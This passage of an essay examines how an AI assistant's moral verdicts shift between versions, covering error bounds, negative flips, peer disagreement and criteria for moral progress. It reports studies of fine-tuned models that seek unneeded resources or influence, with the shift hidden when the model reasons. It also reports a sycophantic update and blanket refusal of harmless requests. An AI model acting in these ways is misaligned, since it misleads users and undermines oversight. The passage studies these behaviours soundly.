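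The conclusion is plausible, but the third experiment doesn't establish it beyond doubt. Anyone could think of the extra $100 without help, so the good reasons may have added little. Restating the dilemma may also have prompted some people to reconsider it. The groups that received good reasons or no reasons moved 8.4 points on average, which implies a shift of roughly 10 points with good reasons if the groups were about equal in size. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit from the reasons.

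*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) did find that reasons mattered. In the study, 165 participants in Russia responded to 18 trolley-type dilemmas. Some heard a supposed AI give answers that usually went against the local moral norm, either alone or with a short philosophical justification. The average distance between participants' answers and the AI's was 1.56 without a justification and 1.23 with one, so the justification increased conformity. For participants who faced six actors posing as a unanimous majority, the distance was 1.12. People may need a reason before they accept a verdict that strikes them as wrong, but a bare recommendation may be enough when both options seem defensible.

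The care-home case is of the second kind. If the British results carry over to it, a silent change could alter what users believe without much resistance from them. They would question talk of sentient laptops, but probably not a sensible-sounding answer that contradicts last month's. However, the experiments were short, and participants judged written scenarios with nothing at stake for themselves. The brother might think much harder before telling his sister to keep their father at home.

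### One reason among others

Lange asks how much weight a user should give an AI system that is more reliable than she is. According to the view he calls AI preemptionism, the system's output should replace her own reasons. Suppose the system is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and she is right on 70, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions, and the system will be right on 27 of those. If she follows her own judgment on a random half of the disagreements, she will get 80 questions right instead of the 90 she would get by always deferring. Overriding the system therefore helps only if she can tell when it is wrong.

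Lange rejects preemptionism because users may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know, and because someone who discards her own reasons has no way to notice the system's mistakes. On his total evidence view, an AI output is a contributory reason that the user should combine with her own. She should defer except in four situations, where she should withhold or reconsider deference: when the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, when there are signs of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, and when she has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

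That final instruction is in tension with the rest of the view, because a user who defers whenever none of the four situations arises behaves much like a preemptionist with a list of exceptions. But Lange requires continuing checks of reliability before a system counts as an authority, and he thinks few current systems qualify. His best candidates are narrow systems, such as medical imaging tools that have passed rigorous clinical tests. A general assistant that gives moral advice falls far short of that standard.

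The idea of a contributory reason also makes the argument from silent change more precise. If an adviser gives the right answer with probability r on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is right, its verdict should multiply the odds of that answer by

r / (1 − r)

If r is 0.9, someone who was undecided should become 90 percent confident in the adviser's verdict. Now suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an update has replaced this adviser with one that is right only half the time. Her estimate of r, and therefore her confidence, falls to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. That may no longer be enough to settle a serious question by itself. Nobody can give such precise figures for moral advice, so the calculation shows only that a silent change can weaken the evidence an adviser provides without making it worthless.

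### What the siblings may rely on

The daughter's deference would have been doubtful even in March. If she had never used the assistant for moral questions, she had no track record to judge it by, and nothing in the case suggests she had other evidence of its reliability. She could reasonably have used it to learn about the risks of dementia at home, since she could check those claims with her father's doctor. She could then have decided for herself how much the promise weighed against those risks.

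Her brother might think he has better grounds for deferring in July because she told him how thoughtful the assistant had been in the spring. He doesn't know that she used a different version. He may be blameless if he defers, but her praise gives little support to the answer he receives. If the developer had told him about the update, he would at least have known to ask whether her praise still applied.

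If the siblings compare their answers, both have reason to stop deferring. Unless they have evidence that one version is more reliable than the other, they are in the situation Lange describes, where a comparable authority disagrees. The July version's being newer isn't enough evidence. They can still use both answers as lists of considerations to weigh. If the March answer made the daughter realise how likely her father was to spend another night outdoors, she still has that reason in July, whatever the new version advises.

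## What disagreement between versions says about reliability

If the question in the care-home case has one right answer, at least one version of the assistant got it wrong. The same reasoning, applied to many cases, gives a minimum for how often an adviser errs, even if nobody knows the right answers.

### The error bound

Suppose someone puts the same cases to an old and a new version, and every case has exactly one right verdict. Let d be the disagreement rate, the share of cases on which the versions give different verdicts. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares that the old and the new version get wrong. Two different verdicts can't both be right, so every disagreement contributes at least one error. Therefore

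e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

The worse version must err on at least d/2 of the cases, because two numbers below d/2 can't add up to d.

For yes-or-no verdicts there is an exact formula. If both versions are wrong about such a case, they gave the same wrong answer, so the case adds two errors without adding a disagreement. With s for the share of cases that both get wrong,

e₁ + e₂ = d + 2s

Comparing the versions reveals d but not s. Two versions that disagree on 12 percent of cases could each be wrong on 6 percent of them or on 94 percent. In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake prove a slightly stronger bound for models trained by the same method on independent data sets. They also describe the case where the bound is weakest, a learner that always outputs the same answer. A model that told everyone to keep every promise would never disagree with a successor that did the same, however much harm the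 advice caused.

The bound can still serve as an alarm. If a user wants an adviser that is right in at least 95 percent of cases, two versions that meet her standard can disagree in at most 10 percent. A disagreement rate of 12 percent would show that at least one of them falls short. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalizes this reasoning to language models that grade other models' work. The method raises no false alarms, but an alarm shows only that at least one judge in the group is failing.

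### A thousand cases

In an invented example, two versions each give a yes-or-no verdict on 1,000 cases, and someone with perfect moral knowledge marks the answers.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 770 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 |

The old version made 200 errors and the new one makes 140, for a total of 340. The total includes one error for each of the 120 cases on which the versions disagree and two for each of the 110 cases that both got wrong. Someone without the marks could infer only that the two versions made at least 120 errors between them, and that the worse one made at least 60.

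The update is a clear improvement on average. But suppose a user had confirmed all 800 of the old version's right answers and relied on them. The new version would give her wrong answers to 30 of those 800 questions, or 3.75 percent.

When the versions disagree, the new one is right in 90 of 120 cases, or 75 percent. If the 90 and the 30 had been the other way round, it would have been right in only 25 percent, and d would still have been 12 percent. For yes-or-no verdicts, the chance q that the new version is right about a randomly chosen flip is

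q = 1/2 + (e₁ − e₂) / 2d

So a user deciding how far to trust the new verdict on a flipped case needs to know both how much the error rate fell and how often the verdicts changed. Here the error rate fell by 6 points and the versions disagreed on 12 percent of cases, which gives q = 0.5 + 0.06/0.24 = 0.75. If the error rate had fallen by the same amount but the versions had disagreed on 30 percent of cases, q would have been only 0.6.

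### What agreement is worth

The versions agree on 880 cases, and both are wrong on 110 of them. That error rate of 12.5 percent is only slightly below the new version's overall rate of 14 percent, so in this example the old version's agreement adds little reason to trust the new version's answer.

The example assumes many shared errors, and real models do share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Successive releases from one developer usually have both features, so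 their agreement is probably weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers.

Legal questions show a similar pattern. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If several versions of an assistant were polled about a promise, most of them could likewise agree on a wrong answer.

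Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, report that when the same network is trained twice on the same data from different random starting points, the rate at which the two copies disagree is close to their error rate. If this held for successive assistants, d would estimate the error rate, rather than only giving a lower bound on the combined errors. But developers usually change the data and training when they replace an assistant, and disagreement would not reveal errors that both versions inherited from common human opinion.

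### Updates that improve the average and still mislead users

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how such updates affect the people who rely on a system. Participants played a game in which they decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, and its mistakes followed a pattern, such as always misjudging blue squares, so players could learn when to ignore it.

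Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. When the updated version made mistakes on objects on which its advice had been correct, participants did worse than they would have without the update. When the update only removed old mistakes, they did better. The researchers call this second kind of update compatible with the user's experience.

Ordinary training doesn't produce compatible updates by itself. Bansal and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict which hospital patients would die, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model was better overall, but it was right on only 40 percent of the cases the first had got right.

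*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. The greater danger is that they keep trusting it in the same kinds of cases as before.

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model gets right and the new one gets wrong. The term comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), an Amazon study of image classifiers. The study compared two networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Each was right on 78.3 percent of images, but they differed on 10.4 percent. If moral training behaves similarly, a developer could retrain a model on the same data with the same aims and still reverse some of its verdicts.

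Yan and colleagues count negative flips as a share of all cases, which gives 3 percent in the invented example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts them as a share of the cases the old version got right, which gives 3.75 percent. The second figure is closer to the experience of a user who was satisfied with the old version.

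Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one more closely where the old one was right. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, this cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 percent of all cases while the error rate stayed near 30 percent. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues adapted the idea to language models and reduced negative flips by up to 40 percent. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the measure to teaching a model when not to answer, so that the model doesn't start withholding answers it used to get right. Like the compatibility score, all these methods need an answer key, which contested moral questions lack.

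The newest studies suggest that small gains in average accuracy can hide much larger changes on individual questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of small open models, ten times each, and counted a question as changed only if the difference exceeded the estimated noise. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0 percent of questions improving and 10.3 percent getting worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, it rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3 percent improving and 12.7 percent getting worse. The newer model therefore did better on only 52 percent of the changed questions in the Llama pair and 55 percent in the Qwen pair.

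Some of these changes may be due to chance. For the Qwen pair, the number of questions on which the newer model did worse was no higher than random shuffling of the version labels could produce. The losses also varied by subject. The newer Llama model did worse in physics and the newer Qwen model did worse in law, while each improved in the other three subjects tested. Qwen's better average would have misled a user who asked only about law.

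Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of errors introduced by a new model version. They tested whether the new model's confidence could identify negative flips, which are questions the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. On one large multiple-choice test, among questions the old model had answered correctly, the new model was less confident in a negative flip than in an unaffected answer at least 82 percent of the time. When it wasn't known which old answers were right, the figure fell to between 59 and 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. No other signal worked across all tasks and updates. This is discouraging for moral advice, because users don't know which of the old version's answers were right.

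### A better judge, an equal or a different one

A user who learns of a flip has to decide how much weight to give the newer version. Philosophers discuss a similar question, which they call peer disagreement. An epistemic peer is someone about as well placed as you are to judge a question. On the equal weight view, as stated in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013), you should move your confidence halfway towards a peer's when she disagrees with you. If you are 80 percent sure that the promise binds and she is 20 percent sure, you should end up at 50 percent.

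If two versions are peers, meaning equally accurate, then e₁ − e₂ is zero and the formula for q gives the same result, one half. A user with nothing else to go on should then be undecided about a flipped case.

Critics of the equal weight view object that it would leave people with no opinion on any contested moral question, since they can always find a thoughtful person who disagrees. Weatherson discusses the further difficulty that many philosophers reject the view, so anyone who holds it seems bound to become less confident in it. Both objections matter less here, because someone who has merely deferred to the March version has no reasoning of her own to stand by, and the even odds follow from equal accuracy whether or not the view is true in general.

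Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends the equal weight view by arguing that, without it, you could come to think yourself a better judge than an adviser merely by noting how often she disagreed with you. A developer could make the same mistake by treating every flip between versions as an error that the new version had corrected. In the invented example, the developer would count the 120 flips as an improvement of 12 points, when the real improvement was 6.

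Elga also describes a stronger relation, in which you treat an adviser as a guru and believe whatever you expect she would believe if she had your extra evidence. Your future self can be a guru, because she normally knows everything you know now and more. A new release may not be a guru for the old one. Elga has to amend the principle for cases where the future self has lost information, and Cacioli's results suggest that models can lose abilities in an update. The new version may also respond differently to the same evidence, which would make it more like another person than like an older and wiser self.

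A third possibility is that the versions differ in a single value that affects many of their judgments. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate often disagree about many connected questions too, such as what makes a life valuable. Neither can then easily establish that the other is a peer, since any check of the other's record would rely on the disputed views. An update that gave loyalty less weight throughout would create the same problem. Its flips would all result from that one difference in values, so one couldn't count and compare them as separate slips.

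It therefore seems right to start by calling a new release "merely different" from the old one. Evidence that its moral judgment is better could justify calling it a superior, and evidence that it is equally accurate could justify calling it a peer. Until a user has either, she can reasonably assume that when the two versions give opposite verdicts, each is equally likely to be right. That assumption reflects her ignorance, not a finding that the versions are equally good.

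### Where the bound fails

The bound assumes one right verdict per case, but some cases have several acceptable ones. Echterhoff and colleagues note that a model can switch between two correct answers, a change that ordinary counts of negative flips leave out. If both verdicts were acceptable in 50 of the 120 flips, the minimum combined error rate would fall from 12 to 7 percent. However, someone has to make moral judgments to identify those 50, so the bound loses its main advantage, which is that it needs no answer key.

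Relativism is a deeper challenge to the bound. If a verdict is true only relative to a moral standard, and the two versions express different standards, both could be right about every flipped case. The disagreement rate would then measure how far the standards diverge. The bound holds again once the standard is fixed. If the daughter's own standard is the one that matters, "you must keep the promise" and "you need not" can't both be right for her, so an adviser that gives her both answers has been wrong once.

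Finally, two versions may answer the same question differently because their answers assume different facts. The siblings' description doesn't mention whether the family could pay for a carer at night. The March answer may assume that it couldn't, and the July answer that it could. Each might be right for the situation it assumes, so the change wouldn't prove that either version reasoned badly about promises. One test is to add the missing fact and ask both versions again. If they then agreed, the original fault was giving a firm verdict without stating what it depended on.

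## What makes a change of verdict an improvement

Neither the number of disagreements between two versions of an assistant nor their release dates can show which one gives better advice. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and restored the earlier version within days. The update and the rollback can't both have improved the advice, because the second change undid the first.

A moral improvement is a shift towards verdicts that morally relevant reasons support better. Let S(v, R) stand for how strongly a body of reasons R supports a verdict v. An update that changes the verdict on a case from v₁ to v₂ improves it if

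S(v₂, R) > S(v₁, R)

R is the same on both sides and contains the best reasons anyone can now find, including facts that nobody knew when the first version answered. Nobody can put exact numbers on S, but the notation shows that the comparison doesn't depend on the dates, so the older version's verdict can be the better one.

Drift is a change of verdict that no good reason explains. An improvement is a change to a better verdict, whatever the reason for it, so a single change can be both. For example, a developer might adjust a reward signal to please users and happen to produce a better verdict on promises. A change can also be neither. If a developer corrects an error that had been offsetting another one, the verdict may get worse even though there was a good reason for the change. Someone who needs advice today cares mostly about how good the new verdict is, but someone deciding whether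 to trust the next update also needs to know why the verdict changed.

### Correcting an error or removing a bias

The least controversial sign of improvement is that the change removed a mistake. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* observes that people readily reject judgments they know rest on bad information, faulty deductions or personal interest. Suppose an assistant advises a man to report a colleague for theft because it misread the company's expenses policy. Nobody needs a moral theory to see that a version that reads the policy correctly gives better advice.

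The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, shows why such corrections are so convincing. Usually we decide whether a change of view was a gain by comparing the old view with the new one. But when someone has cleared up a confusion or noticed a neglected factor, we can trust her new view because of how she reached it. In Taylor's example, a boy called Pete screams at his parents, is arrogant towards his younger siblings and constantly feels cheated. He comes to see that he had been assuming, without quite realising it, that the eldest child deserves more. He would never have defended that principle, and he can't keep believing it once he recognises it. He can be confident that he has grown morally without first working out everything that family members owe one another.

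This criterion leaves many disputes open. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* calls filtering judgments this way "rather undemanding", because judgments that contradict each other often survive it. The siblings in the care-home case could both have their facts right, have nothing to gain, and still disagree.

People also dispute what counts as a distortion. The political philosopher John Rawls suggested setting aside judgments that are closely bound up with one's own interests. Edward (2022) reports in *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests* that Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object to this. The suggestion does seem too strong. An interest is a reason to check a judgment more carefully, but an enslaved person's enormous stake in whether slavery is wrong is no reason to discard her judgment that it is.

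### Bringing principles and judgments into better fit

Rawls's own method goes further than removing mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in light of relevant arguments and theories. A person starts from her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is calm, well informed and without a stake in the answer. She then looks for principles that account for them, and when a principle and a judgment conflict, she can revise either. If she believes that people must always keep their promises, but also that a doctor may miss a promised lunch to treat a stranger's heart attack, she will probably qualify the principle. If she judges a friend's lie more leniently than a stranger's and can't find an acceptable principle to justify the difference, she may give up the judgment.

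In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person only makes her initial views more consistent. Wide reflective equilibrium also requires her to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from other fields. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this process, but people can get closer.

The criterion would count an update to an AI adviser as an improvement if the model's verdicts and principles fitted together better after its developers had considered serious alternatives. The new version need not repeat old verdicts. Seth Lazar argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that coherence doesn't mean obeying past judgments, and that an apparent contradiction is a reason to revise something.

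Lazar and his colleagues Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury tested one part of coherence. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, ordered so that each statement gave a stronger reason for choosing it than the last, and had models choose between these statements and 30 others. A coherent model should choose a statement more often as the reason gets stronger. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent, compared with 10 percent for one model without post-training. Lazar doesn't expect these forced choices to predict what models do in practice, but the results suggest that even good models could be more coherent in this way.

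The criterion's main weakness is that an adviser can achieve good fit too easily, by dropping any judgments that conflict with its principles. A model that told everyone to keep every promise would fit its principle perfectly. Critics also object that a set of beliefs may be coherent but false. On the standard account, someone who sincerely and calmly judged that random killing was a duty could start from that judgment.

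Some critics therefore want a stricter filter on the judgments people start from. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough* that the method is stronger if people assess distorted judgments during the process instead of excluding them beforehand. That is reasonable only if the process is wide enough to expose the distortions.

Another difficulty is that one person can reach different equilibria at different times, even if the relevant facts stay the same. Rawls conceded that there may be no unique equilibrium. The March and July versions could therefore each have principles and judgments that fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon recommends tracing two equilibria back to the point where they diverged and asking whether one decision made there was worse than the other. If neither was worse, the two equilibria may be equally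 justified, and moving from one to the other would be neither an improvement nor a decline.

### Explaining the other view's mistake

Taylor thinks we can choose rationally between two moral outlooks, even if the two sides don't already accept a common standard, by asking how well each outlook accounts for the other. He takes a scientific example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves without a mover, so they looked in vain for something that was still pushing a cannonball after it left the cannon. Later theories of inertia dropped the assumption that continued motion needs a cause, and could explain both the cannonball's flight and why the Aristotelians had got stuck. The Aristotelians couldn't explain the success of the new physics in the same way, so moving from the old theory to the new one was a gain.

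Taylor's moral example is the gruesome public executions of eighteenth-century Europe. He argues that people at the time saw pain as a reason against such punishments, but thought it was outweighed by the need to restore an order built into the universe, which a terrible crime had disturbed and only a terrible punishment would repair. Once people stopped believing in that order, it no longer outweighed the reason against causing pain. People who hold the later view can therefore explain why earlier people accepted torture and which belief misled them. Taylor allows that the change also had other causes, some of which may have been sinister.

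He concludes only that the new view is "less false" than the old one, and a third view may turn out to be better than both. A comparative conclusion suits the choice between two versions of an adviser, because a user can know that the July version is an improvement without proof that it is right.

In Taylor's examples the test favours the later view, but it can also favour an earlier one. OpenAI could explain some of the advice from its April 2025 update as the effect of a reward signal that encouraged agreement. There is no obvious explanation of the same kind for thinking that the earlier version's advice was a mistake and that the update corrected it.

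Such explanations are easy to invent. A defender of the July verdict could call the March version timid, and the other side could reply that the July version is sentimental. Lazar points out that current models can readily produce ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem. Calling someone timid doesn't meet Taylor's requirement that a good explanation rely on something the other side can't clear-headedly deny, such as a contradiction in its own views or a factor it overlooked.

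Taylor admits that some disputes may have no such common ground, especially between very different cultures. A relativist could also accept his history of how punishment changed and reply that the change was an improvement only by the standards of later generations.

### Theories of moral progress

Other philosophers have proposed accounts of moral progress in whole societies. Michele Moody-Adams argues that it comes from a deeper grasp of moral concepts people already have. People who have always condemned cruelty might come to see, for example, that keeping a prisoner alone for years is cruel. Philip Kitcher treats morality as a human invention for dealing with problems of living together, especially people's failure to respond to one another's needs. On his view, progress means solving such problems better and doesn't require a final goal.

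In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell recognise several kinds of moral progress. They focus particularly on inclusion, which means extending moral standing to people and animals previously denied it. They also count it as progress when people stop condemning harmless behaviour.

Taylor's account of history gives inclusion some support. He observes that Buddhism in India, Christianity in the Mediterranean world and Islam in Indonesia spread largely without conquest, and suggests that people were drawn to them partly because they showed greater respect for individual human beings. He accepts that this appeal alone doesn't show that reason favours such respect.

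These theories explain the abolition of slavery better than a changed verdict about a promise. Both versions of the assistant already consider the father's and the daughter's interests. Someone could describe the March verdict as a deeper understanding of care and the July verdict as a deeper understanding of promises. A theory of progress is more useful when an update changes whose interests the assistant considers, for example if a new version begins to consider the suffering of farm animals. Even then, a person who rejects the theory's values has no reason to accept its measure of progress.

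### Five kinds of change

The four criteria give different results for changes that might look alike to a user.

| What changed the verdict | Corrects an error or bias | Improves fit | Explains the other verdict's mistake | Fits a theory of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new fact | Yes | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |
| Removal of a bias | Yes | Usually | Yes | Often |
| New weights for two values, with no new reason | No | Possibly | No | Rarely |
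| A move in public opinion | Only by luck | Possibly | Not by itself | Sometimes |
| The developer's commercial or legal interest | Only by luck | Possibly | Not by itself | Only by luck |

Suppose new research showed that people with dementia did much better at home with a night carer than anyone had expected. If a new version used this research, we could explain why its predecessor had favoured the care home. Removing a bias has a similar effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that telling a dilemma from another person's point of view often changed models' verdicts. If a new version gave the same answer whichever sibling told the story, it would have removed a contradiction that was hard to justify.

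A developer might instead make promises count for more and safety for less in every case, without having found anything wrong with the old balance. Defenders of each version could say the other gives one value too little weight, and both sets of verdicts might be coherent. This change is drift by definition, although the new verdicts may be no worse than the old ones. Users who accepted the old balance have no reason to change their minds.

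Public opinion is harder to classify because it can be indirect evidence. Suppose polls move towards allowing assisted dying and the next version of a model follows. The poll numbers are not a reason for or against helping someone to die, but people may have changed their minds because they had listened to dying patients, and what they learned could be a good reason. Some philosophers propose using the public's judgments about particular cases as a check on theorists, whose judgments may depend too much on their principles.

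Common research methods can hide this distinction. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowdworkers or experts. Only 10 assessed whether the answers were reasonable even if they didn't match a reference. If the reference answers are what most people currently think, a model that follows opinion will seem to improve regardless of why opinion changed.

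A developer's interest can also lead to a good verdict by accident. After a lawsuit, a company might train its assistant to recommend the safest option in every family dispute. The company's wish to reduce its legal risk doesn't help a daughter decide what she owes her father, but the advice she gets might still be right. That depends on whether there would be good reasons for it even if the company had nothing to gain.

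Checking whether the verdicts respond to those reasons also helps. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali studied how models respond when users want help getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules. They chose harmless requests and added control cases in which refusal would be justified. The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate throughout, whereas Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the cases. Lazar thinks OpenAI's Model Spec is the likely cause. A shift towards blanket refusal would produce some correct refusals without making the model better at recognising when a rule deserves obedience.

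The criteria can also conflict. The bigoted doctor's verdicts all fit a single principle, that only patients of his own religion can face the truth with dignity. If he learns that this is false but hasn't yet decided what to do instead, his beliefs are more accurate but fit together less well. Correcting errors should take priority here, since good fit among mistaken beliefs is worth little. Greater inclusion can also disrupt settled judgments, as when a society begins to treat women as men's equals and has to rethink marriage and work. Taylor's criterion helps to show that this disruption was worthwhile, because people who hold the newer view can identify false beliefs about women's abilities on which the old judgments relied.

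### Whether every era calls its latest view progress

People have often thought their own era's morality better than the past's, and developers routinely present new models as better than old ones. A sceptic may conclude that calling a change of verdict an improvement just means that the new verdict matches what we think now.

Some methods are open to this objection. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a system for training AI to follow and anticipate moral progress. They fine-tuned models on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and used the models' answers to questions about values as a stand-in for the values of each period. One of their tests rewards a model for being close to the values of later centuries, so a model from any century can get the highest possible score by matching the values of the twenty-first. This scoring treats the latest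 values in the data as the best ones, even though Qiu and colleagues chose not to assume in advance which direction progress takes, to guard against misuse of their work.

The first three criteria avoid this because the latest view can fail them. For example, Taylor argues in his discussion of women's rights that once people could imagine equal status for women, opponents had to justify an exception, for instance by claiming that women were less capable. People could test such claims by giving women the opportunities in question, and they turned out to be false. A new fashion or a product announcement doesn't by itself expose such an error in the older view.

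The sceptic is right that the people applying these criteria also belong to an era and may share blind spots. That is a good reason to make only comparative claims, which later evidence can overturn.

### What improvement means if moral truth is in dispute

A moral realist holds that moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, an improvement should bring verdicts closer to those answers, although a well-supported verdict can still be false. Changes in reflective equilibrium don't count against realism, because a person's beliefs can become better justified while the moral facts stay the same.

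For an ideal observer theorist, a change of verdict is an improvement if it brings the verdict closer to what a fully informed and impartial judge would approve of. Changes that come from learning new facts or removing bias are central examples. A change that comes from weighting values differently is an improvement only if such judges would agree on the new weighting.

Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes instead of describing moral facts. An expressivist who calls the July verdict better is endorsing it, but she doesn't have to endorse every attitude she has. The philosopher Simon Blackburn argues that we can see our own attitudes as open to improvement, for example through better information or greater sympathy.

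A relativist can recognise improvement by a given standard. If the daughter's own standard requires her to consider her father's fear of the care home, advice that takes it into account is better by that standard. When the standard itself changes, the relativist can judge the change by the old standard or the new one, but not by a standard that applies to everyone.

Despite these differences, all four can usually count correcting a factual error as an improvement. They are more likely to disagree about a change in the weight given to safety and promises.

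### What would justify the July verdict

The siblings gave the assistant the same facts, so the July verdict can't rest on anything new about their father. To count as an improvement, it would need support from a general fact or a consideration that the March answer missed, or from the discovery of a bias in that answer.

The March answer covered only two options, leaving the father at home as he was and moving him to a care home. A good July answer might add a third, in which the family shuts off the gas, fits an alarm to the front door and has someone stay at night. If that would make him safe enough, the daughter could protect him and keep her promise, so the danger would no longer justify breaking it. This answer would correct a specific mistake in the March reasoning, the assumption that the danger at home couldn't be reduced. A defender of the March verdict couldn't easily dismiss the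 correction, because it serves the father's safety, which that verdict put first.

The same reasoning should apply whichever sibling asks, and to a son who had made the same promise to his mother. It would also limit the July verdict. The promise might still have to give way if the family couldn't afford a night carer, or if the father still got out, so a flat answer that she must keep it would be too strong.

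If the July version replied only that promises matter more than safety, it would state a different weighting without giving a reason. But even the better answer wouldn't show why the verdict changed, because a model can produce a good argument for a conclusion that its training favoured for some other reason. So the July verdict could be an improvement even if it resulted from drift.

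## Tests that separate improvement from drift

To apply these criteria to a real update, a developer or an outside researcher first has to establish that the model's verdicts changed. They can then look for the cause, check how the model's confidence moved over time, and compare the reasons each version gives. Because these steps don't require an answer key, they are worth trying on moral questions, but someone still has to judge whether the new verdicts are better.

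### Establishing that something changed

Before relying on a scale, a laboratory checks that it gives the same reading twice for the same object. Kaplan (2026) applies this idea to language models in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, where "drift" means any shift in a model's tendencies. His questions test how a model behaves as an AI system, such as whether it declines resources or influence that its task doesn't require. They aren't requests for moral advice, but the same method would work on moral dilemmas.

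Kaplan first measures the noise by having each model answer every question twice. On the questions about resources and influence, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. In 2 of 40 such comparisons, the difference was large enough to look like a real change, which is about the number expected by chance with a 95 percent confidence interval.

Kaplan also asks each of his 30 questions on a trait in six wordings, which guards against the problem in the trolley studies, where one prompt produced most of the apparent shift. But the six answers are not independent evidence, because a model that answers one wording in a certain way will probably answer the others similarly. Kaplan therefore treats the question as the unit of analysis. In his data, this similarity made the variance of a comparison up to three times larger than it would have been with independent answers.

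The next figure to report is the smallest shift that the test would detect 80 percent of the time:

minimum detectable shift = 2.8 × standard error

With 30 questions per trait, this was roughly 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the trait. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions.

Developers who find no shift between versions should also report how large a shift they could have missed. Kaplan takes the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and reports the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains it. For example, an interval from −2 to 4 points gives a bound of ±4, so a developer could report that an update changed the share of "keep the promise" answers by at most 4 points. This is more informative than reporting no significant difference, which might only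 mean that the test was too small.

Kaplan then shifted some models on purpose. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, and varied the share of training answers that were subtly harmful. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each resulting model declined unnecessary resources or influence than the version fine-tuned only on correct answers.

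| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The 75 percent model shifted by 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and by 30.4 points with reasoning off. A test run only with reasoning on would have missed the change. Measurements of the model's internal activity also changed steadily with the harmful share, so the training had changed the model even when its reasoned answers looked the same.

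In a separate run with the 75 percent model, a few sentences of reasoning (256 tokens) were enough to hide most of the shift, reducing it from 20.9 to 4.7 points. The model's written reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers, so it wasn't planning something harmful and then giving a harmless answer. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. He also suggests that reasoning may allow the original safety training to take effect again.

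A test of moral advice should therefore cover every setting that people use. If a developer tests its assistant only with long reasoning but gives some users a faster mode, those users may receive verdicts that nobody checked. Kaplan's two models are far smaller than the leading assistants, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in those assistants.

Averages can hide changes here too. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, Kaplan's overall score didn't change, but the scores for two traits clearly did.

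Kaplan could call his shift harmful because he chose questions whose right answers no reasonable reviewer would dispute. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about the father's promise, though. The same procedure might show that the share of "keep it" answers had risen from 10 to 90 percent, and the siblings would still disagree about whether that was progress.

### Tracing the cause

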